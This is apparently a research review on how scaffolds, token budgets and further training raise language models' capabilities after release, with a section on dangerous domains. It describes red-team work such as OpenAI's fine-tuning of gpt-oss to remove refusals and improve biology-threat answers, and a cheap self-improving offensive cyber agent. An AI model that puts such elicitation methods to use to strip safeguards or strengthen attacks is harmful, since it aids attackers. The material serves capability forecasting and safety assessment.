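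On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the team scaffold, a gap of 28 points. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models ended 314 attempts early, all in the two more structured scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. Excluding them may overstate the structured scaffolds' performance, because the fault arose in attempts long enough for the software to have deleted earlier steps, and those attempts may have involved harder questions.

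ReAct also had different tools. Its agent operated a web browser and had no text editor, while the team and plan-first scaffolds both had a search service and an editor. Only the comparison between those two therefore isolates the effect of the scaffold's structure.

| Model, on the harder questions | Best minus worst of the three scaffolds, in points (95% interval) | Team minus plan-first, same tools (95% interval) |
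|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 (21 to 36) | 1 (−4 to 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 (13 to 33) | 4 (−4 to 12) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 (17 to 36) | 26 (17 to 36) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 (10 to 24) | −11 (−19 to −4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 (2 to 13) | −4 (−9 to 1) |

For Opus, the gap almost disappears when the tools are the same, so better tools may explain much of its gain over ReAct. Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study, did far worse when it had to plan first. The middle column also overstates the differences somewhat, because the best of three scores minus the worst is never negative, even if only chance separates them.

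Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already plans in its own reasoning. Liu and Han found tentative evidence of this in one small model. When reasoning was switched off, its score fell by 11 points in the bare mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two fuller harnesses.

Scaffolds can also greatly affect cost. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of 18 models tested on a range of agent benchmarks, typically with both a general-purpose scaffold and one specialised for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which they compare with roughly two years of falling prices for running models. Such a saving lets many more people afford to reach the best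 achievable score, though it doesn't raise that score.

They also found that, for a given benchmark and price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. If expensive models tend to be better, this overstates the relative effect of scaffolds, because holding price fixed removes part of the models' contribution. Their results also depend on the baseline, a single general-purpose scaffold that requires the model to write Python code for every action. They warn that some specialised scaffolds may suit their benchmark and little else.

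### Why the results differ

A poor baseline can make almost any scaffold look good. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In 2024, METR found that two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games had a similar effect. In such cases the gain comes from repairing a fault and counts as capability that evaluators missed. A forecaster who has already assumed a competent scaffold should not add it again as a later gain.

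Training can make a model work better in one scaffold than in others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suspect that Anthropic may gain from developing Claude and Claude Code together, because Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. Other results show little sign of this advantage. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On their larger set, Claude Code's lead of about 2 points was not significant. If a developer plans to train a model inside its own scaffold, the resulting gain belongs in the central forecast.

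The length of the task seems to matter more. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode across ten open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 33.7% and 34.3% in the two harnesses when repairing bugs, which usually means changing a few functions. When writing whole programs from scratch, it scored 7.3 points higher in OpenCode. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a specialist harness, and the gains came mainly on tasks with many steps. But in METR's tests, which include long tasks, Claude Code and Codex gave no clear advantage.

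Hu and colleagues also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on the program-writing tasks. With Qwen3.7-Max, file tools added 4.6 points, and helper agents with narrow jobs, such as testing the program's behaviour, added 5.9. Helpers with general job descriptions lowered the score. Compressing the record of earlier steps cut the tokens in the model's input by more than half but lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. All the components together added 7.4 points, less than the sum of the two largest individual gains.

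The evidence is divided on whether scaffolds help stronger models less. On bug repair, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On writing whole programs, only the strongest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models but found no such pattern on the harder questions. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models' results varied less between harnesses when 80% of the marks counted as a pass (a correlation of −0.73), but not when a pass required full marks (+0.16). A developer planning a stronger model therefore can't assume that scaffolds will add less to it.

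Some scaffolds also score higher because they use more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams of agents the same tools, prompts and compute in 260 configurations. Team performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that splits easily into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent already scored above about 45%. Spending more doesn't always help either. Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain.

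Whether to measure a scaffold's gain at equal cost depends on the threat. For an amateur with a small budget, the gain at equal cost is the relevant figure. A state agency can pay for many more tokens, so its gain also includes whatever the extra computation achieves.

### How much does run-time compute add?

METR's 2024 agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens, but newer models can benefit from far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), plotted score against token budget for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models ran on five ordinary benchmarks in the same simple scaffold, with five attempts per task in each condition. The limits were 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. When the record of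 an attempt grew too long, the scaffold replaced earlier steps with a summary.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) summarises the resulting curves:

| Benchmark | Change in token budget | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 1 million to 10 million | Up about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1 million to 5 million | Up about 22% |
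| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Beyond the usual budget | Little or no change |

On TerminalBench, scores were still rising at ten times the usual budget. If scores on the software benchmarks rose evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget would raise them by about 7%, so equal improvements would require larger and larger increases in the budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. Newer models also gained more from extra computation than older ones, so a forecaster who assumes that next year's model will gain only as much as last year's did may underestimate it.

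Some of these gains depend on favourable conditions. In half of the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each submission was right and let it try again, up to 999 times. This kind of feedback is available to a programmer with good automated tests but not to someone asking for medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission helped on every benchmark, and that feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

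*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows the curve further, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, for four agent systems on four benchmarks. It uses Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one person makes ten times as many independent attempts as another and each keeps their best, the first will have the better result ten times out of eleven, which is also odds of 10 to 1. Making ten times as many independent attempts is therefore always worth 400 points, provided that someone can recognise the best one. All four systems kept improving over the whole range, but beyond some number of tokens, making a session ten times longer gained less than 400 points, and it became more efficient to start new sessions.

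If a model's score is still rising at the end of a test, the final score is only a lower bound. METR argued in July 2026 that a score at one fixed level of spending is an unsatisfactory measure in such cases, and that evaluators could instead report how much each increase in spending adds. Some well-known comparisons with people also used budgets that now look small. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), joelbkr points to PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, on which people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The difference in time mattered little in April 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but joelbkr expects models from a year later to make much better use of the extra time.

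Larger token budgets can also increase a model's capabilities after release, without any new invention. AISI notes that as tokens become cheaper, more people can use capabilities that were once prohibitively expensive. A developer can estimate part of this gain before release by testing the model at budgets that few customers can yet afford.

### Scaffolds that nobody has built yet

Most of these studies compare scaffolds that existed at the same time, so they can't show how fast scaffolds improve. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues acknowledge this about their own data. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed one scaffold over time, running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, on 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice each and always with the same model. The share of bugs fixed fluctuated around 30.5% with no significant trend, and it peaked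 at 39% in an early release. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Liu and Han found something similar when they ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks in both a year-old release of Claude Code and the current version. The number of tasks solved differed by at most one.

Routine updates to a mature scaffold therefore seem to add little to a fixed model, at least on bug repair. But these updates are all variations on one idea, a loop in which the model acts and reads the result, so comparing them shows little about what a new idea could add. A comparison of prompts in 2021 would likewise have missed how much step-by-step reasoning could add. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues think scaffolds could soon converge on the best available designs and then improve slowly, or AI systems could begin to invent better ones, but their data don't show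 which is more likely.

A future scaffold may also work poorly with an old model, because its designers will probably tune it for newer models. That would limit what customers gain from it. Someone who holds the weights could avoid this by fine-tuning the old model to use the new scaffold.

Replacing one competent scaffold with another usually changes a score by a few points, but for some combinations of model, scaffold and task the change has been 10 to 25 points. A forecast should allow for these exceptions as well as the average, because someone trying to misuse a model can try many scaffolds and keep the best. The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks, where scaffolds have made the most difference and scores are often still rising when the token budget runs out.

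## How much does further training of the same base model add?

Further training can raise a score much more than changing the scaffold usually does. In 2024, for example, METR attributed a 26-point gain for GPT-4 to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic provided better evidence in November and December 2026, when they published the pretraining loss of their models since GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. Anthropic compared these figures with scores on an index of overall capability. When two models have the same loss but different scores, most of the difference must come from what the developer did after pretraining.

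### How training shifts a model's behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and post-training changes those probabilities. Fine-tuning makes responses like the developer's examples more likely, and reinforcement learning does the same for the model's own high-reward responses. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original, so that it doesn't learn to produce strange text that happens to earn a reward.

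Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty. If the base model gives response *y* the probability *p*₀(*y*), the response earns reward *R*(*y*), and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then the trained model gives it the probability

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

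where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model solves a maths problem in 1% of attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With *β* = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*⁵, or about 148. The odds go from 1:99 to 148:99, so the trained model solves the problem 60% of the time. With a weaker penalty, *β* = 0.1, this rises to more than 99%.

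The pretraining loss reflects none of these gains because it describes only the base model. Many of the gains also depend on the model reasoning at length before it answers, whereas loss measures how well it predicts the next piece of someone else's text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki similarly says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

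### Equal loss, unequal scores

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is based on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's test text therefore corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 40.5% for the correct next token, and GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6%.

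The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September 2026, a rise of about 23 points a year. A gap of a point or two between models means little. On the public index, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, spans about seven points.

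The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures in detail:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company uses its own test data and units. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace. Part of the rise comes from extra run-time compute, which o1 and o3 learned to use well through reinforcement learning.

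GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly better base model. Kaplan, whom Faisal quotes, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. So even if a developer predicts its planned model's loss perfectly, it knows only the approximate minimum of what the finished model will be able to do.

Such gains can come within months of a release. Anthropic released the three Claude models between June 2024 and February 2025, and the index rose by 10.5 points over that period with no change in loss. Most of the increase came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode. A forecast for Claude 3.5 based only on its capabilities at release would have missed the whole increase. OpenAI gained about as much, 10 points, by going from GPT-4o to the much larger GPT-4.5.

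Pretraining loss used to be a better guide to a model's capabilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed alike, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. The paper came out a few months before o1, at a time when developers still spent little compute on reinforcement learning.

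### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

The gain can also be measured by how much pretraining compute it saves. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models got about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training until about September 2024, when the techniques behind reasoning models changed this. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

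That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, the same order of magnitude as the gain of 21 that Ho and colleagues' index formula gave for the step from GPT-4o to o1. Epoch AI warns that its estimate is rough because the data are limited and the effect's size varies by benchmark.

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experiment compute and the post-training data to do so, and was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. If so, further training could have made GPT-4.5 much more capable, and this was foreseeable, but OpenAI never did it. Such a model is hard for a safety assessor to judge, because its measured capability is low for its base model and anyone who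 obtained the weights could try to train it further.

Gains of this kind may have required unusually little extra compute in 2024 and 2025, because post-training started as such a small share of total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would come close to tripling a developer's total training compute, and Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to end within little more than a year.

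### A different balance in 2026

Pachocki's series of losses for OpenAI's base models begins at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was little better. Loss then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and to 0.732 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model, and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is the sevenfold acceleration. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

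Capability growth sped up at a different time from the fall in loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that time. Techkoll reports that when loss began to fall sharply in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's similar one showed a matching change in trend.

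By a rough calculation, the relation between loss and the index held up badly. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, loss fell by 0.141, five times as much. At the earlier ratio, better pretraining alone should have raised the index by about 50 points. It rose by 27, even though OpenAI kept improving its post-training over the same period.

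METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note dated 5 December 2026, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while base-model loss hardly changes. On their account, better use of long reasoning produced most of OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025, and better base models produced more of them in 2026, while overall capability kept rising at a steady rate.

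If that is right, an allowance for post-training gains fitted to one period will be wrong for the other. A forecaster who used OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 would conclude that nearly all progress comes after pretraining, and would underestimate a planned model with a much better base. One who used only the 2026 models might credit the better base with gains that came from reinforcement learning, and so expect too little from further training of a finished model. A forecast needs separate terms for the base model and the training on top of it, each with enough uncertainty to cover both periods.

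The balance at one developer also does not hold for another. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model by November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. The pace at most doubled, since this compares an unreleased model with released ones. METR also considers Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's had stayed flat.

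The fall in OpenAI's loss could also be a one-off. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw is not certain that this caused the fall, but treats it as the default explanation. If it is correct, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research, and post-training would again account for a larger share of progress.

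### How far to trust the loss figures

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o used a newer one with a vocabulary about twice as large. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If the new tokens held 10% more text, for instance, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.82 on the old scale, well below GPT-4's 0.91. Some of the progress that seems to have come from post-training would then have come from pretraining. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would still hold, because all three came after the change.

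The test text is also narrow, since it is all OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that there is not much of it. A developer that put more code into its training mix could lower this loss without improving as much elsewhere, which might explain part of the gap between loss and the index in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. Chance alone seems unlikely to have caused the 2026 drop, since every model predicted the same text and an unlucky choice would have affected them all in much the same way.

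Developers can also shift the loss without changing how well the finished model performs. For example, Kaplan mentions that the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining can make the loss look worse while performance after reinforcement learning stays the same.

The index's capability scores can't fairly rank Claude against GPT, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one. This doesn't affect comparisons within one company's line of models, which the argument about post-training depends on.

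### Does training reveal ability or create it?

Post-training might bring out abilities that the base model already has, or it might add new ones. Pachocki's view that most methods harness intelligence from pretraining is closer to the first possibility, as is Raschka's summary, in which pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Others say that reinforcement learning lets a model discover, by trial and error, solutions that nobody showed it. The loss figures can't show which view is right, because in either case scores would rise while the base model's loss stayed the same.

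Li and Liu propose classifying post-training by its effect on a model's accessible support, which they define as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable and creation if it enlarges the set, regardless of whether the developer used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what the base model already did, while fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can teach behaviour that the base model would never have produced alone.

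They distinguish four cases:

- The base model already behaves in the desired way most of the time, and training makes it more consistent. Following instructions and keeping to a format are often like this.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if someone samples often enough. The 1% maths problem is an example: a hundred attempts at the base model would produce at least one right answer 63% of the time. On a benchmark that allows one attempt, the jump from 1% to 60% looks like a new ability.
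- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, such as a chain of unlikely steps or the use of a tool, which ordinary sampling cannot reliably cross.
- The behaviour lies outside anything the base model can produce, and reweighting cannot reach it at all.

The dispute matters because elicitation has a limit. In the formula above, training multiplies the base model's original probability. At *β* = 0.2, it raises 1% to 60%, but one in a billion to only about 148 in a billion. If reinforcement learning only reweights the base model's outputs, evaluators could estimate the limit in advance by sampling the base model thousands of times and checking whether it ever succeeds. Training that adds search, interaction with an environment, tools or outside information has no such limit, so a base model's best result in a thousand attempts would be a poor guide to what people might eventually get the model to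 do.

Some evidence supports the ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reinforcement learning improved success on the first attempt more than success over many attempts, as we would expect if training mostly made rare successes common.

But even a pure reweighting can greatly improve a model's success on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the base model can already do each one, getting it right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so an evaluator who tried it a thousand times would probably see no successes. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time.

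Whether this counts as elicitation depends on the budget. Someone who can make 100,000 attempts and recognise the successful one had access to the ability before the further training, while someone who can make only a hundred gains it from that training. Li and Liu accept this. They offer accessible support as a way to diagnose a gain, without claiming that there is one correct way to measure it, and they say that it varies with the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the compute budget. A developer that wants to rely on a ceiling in a safety case would therefore have to specify the budget and test the steps of a long task separately. Heavy sampling of the base model is a useful guide to what further training could achieve on short tasks with easily checked answers, but a poor guide for projects that take weeks.

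### Who could repeat these gains

All the models in Kaplan's comparison came from large, planned programmes at two of the richest AI companies. The $2 million in Epoch AI's illustration covers only the final post-training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, including experiments, in 2024, with a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Someone who downloads a model's weights has none of this, and even a state agency that steals them would have to build the environments and find a working training recipe.

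The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are therefore a guide to what a developer can add to its own base model, and gains of that kind belong in its central forecast. An outsider with a small budget might not match that gain through its own training, but may not have to repeat the developer's work. Once a stronger model exists, outsiders can fine-tune an older model on the stronger one's solutions and pay only for the copying. Orca, in the 2023 survey, achieved its gain of about 10 this way. How much an older model can improve by copying probably depends more on the quality of the best available teacher model than on the owner's budget.

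## How large are the gains on dangerous tasks?

Most of the gains described so far are in ordinary skills, such as fixing bugs, solving maths problems and answering questions. Capability thresholds, however, mainly concern carrying out cyberattacks, making biological or chemical weapons, and automating AI research. A scaffold that helps a model repair software will probably also help it attack software, because both tasks involve writing code, running it and reading the result. There is less reason to expect the same scaffold to help someone grow a virus in a laboratory.

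Progress from one model to the next seems to carry over from software work to cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. However, these figures compare different models, and an enhancement to a single model may not carry over as well.

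### Cyberattacks with larger token budgets

Evaluators often test cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran in parallel with Irregular, a company with its own cyber evaluations. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models released in November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

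Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so at the same prices an attempt of that length might cost between $130 and $800, which many criminals could afford.

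Single challenges test skills in isolation, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network mentioned earlier, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Both had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

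McFadyen and colleagues checked whether such curves had levelled off by the end of the test. On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two were the oldest model, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and a newer version of Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high score. By contrast, on SWE-Bench Pro, an ordinary software benchmark, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. An allowance for run-time compute based on that benchmark would therefore be much too small for cyberattacks.

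The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved further into its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier checkpoint. Chance could easily produce that difference. But in three of ten attempts, the later checkpoint also finished a second simulated network that no model had finished before. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one can therefore miss a relevant gain.

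AISI's published time horizons are deliberately low because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold to keep models comparable. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Anyone comparing these horizons with a capability threshold should first add the effect of a larger token budget.

In other respects, the simulated networks make attacks look easier than they are, because they have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on a wider set of simulated networks and found that they could complete a substantial part of a realistic attack. But results varied between runs, and under defensive pressure the models left warning signs and triggered honeypots (decoy systems that reveal an intruder).

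Defenders can use AI too, but extra spending may help them less. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on attack challenges rose steadily with spending, whereas the strongest models nearly reached their best results on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. Those investigations involved searching security logs, which is only one part of defence. Finding and repairing flaws before an attack is more like the attacker's task, and may benefit from spending in the same way.

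### What $36 of computation can add

The token-budget tests left the model and its scaffold unchanged. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked what an attacker could gain by changing them as well. They used an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and allowed it no help from stronger models or outside experts. It could improve in five ways:

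- making repeated attempts at a task;
- taking more steps within each attempt;
- rewriting its own prompt after a failure;
- fine-tuning on its own successful solutions to practice tasks;
- redesigning the workflow of its scaffold.

The main test had 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of them on average. Using less than $36 of computing, eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, the best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. Rewriting the prompt helped most. Fine-tuning also helped, although the model had only 33 successful solutions to learn from. Training for longer on those solutions made the model's attempts less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

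The 58% is the success rate for a single attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. That comparison is fair when an attacker can retry freely, for example when analysing a copy of a program offline, but less fair for a live system that locks an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, which usually takes more computation.

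The experiment shows that a cheap, simple effort can greatly improve a fairly small model's performance on easy tasks, but not that $36 would improve a frontier model by 40%. A frontier developer has already trained its model on many similar tasks, and a model that solves nearly everything in a test has little room to improve.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI tested a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, with far more resources before releasing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a compute budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

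First, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted.

The largest gain in biology was on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to web browsing, so much of the increase was ability that the model already had but safety training had suppressed. Majority voting over repeated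 answers didn't help on the two biology tests where they tried it.

In cybersecurity, the gains were small enough that they could be noise. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the confidence intervals overlapped. None of the other methods tested, including a scaffold that chose among several actions, added more than four points. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and more training on cyber tasks did little to correct them.

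The fine-tuned gpt-oss model was compared with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before fine-tuning.

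OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both domains. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High either. Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add only slightly to the biological capability already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

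This is good evidence about capability that ordinary testing would have missed, but it is not a true upper limit. The training data were limited, the scaffolds were simple, and OpenAI did not restore the hazardous biology texts that it had filtered out of pretraining. The test also could not include techniques invented after August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a model with others already available has a weakness too, since each release in a series may add only a little to the last even though together they cross a threshold.

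### Automated AI research

For AI research, most of the evidence concerns machine-learning engineering, in which an agent builds and improves a model for a defined task. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark with human leaderboards, in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. The largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself instead of only writing a program as text. More elaborate scaffolds added little beyond that, as the results for one open-weight model on 14 tasks show. Each set-up had 24 hours.

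| Set-up | Share of human entries beaten | Tasks on which it earned a medal |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| One agent that can delegate to helpers | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Three independent agents | 67.8% | 52.4% |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 58.9% | 33.3% |

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the single agent with four published research scaffolds, and none beat it with a frontier model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one scaffold had a higher average score than the single agent, but the uncertainty ranges for their medal rates overlapped. *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six research agents on 18 tasks, also found no significant association between how much an agent improved its results and how many tokens or hours it used.

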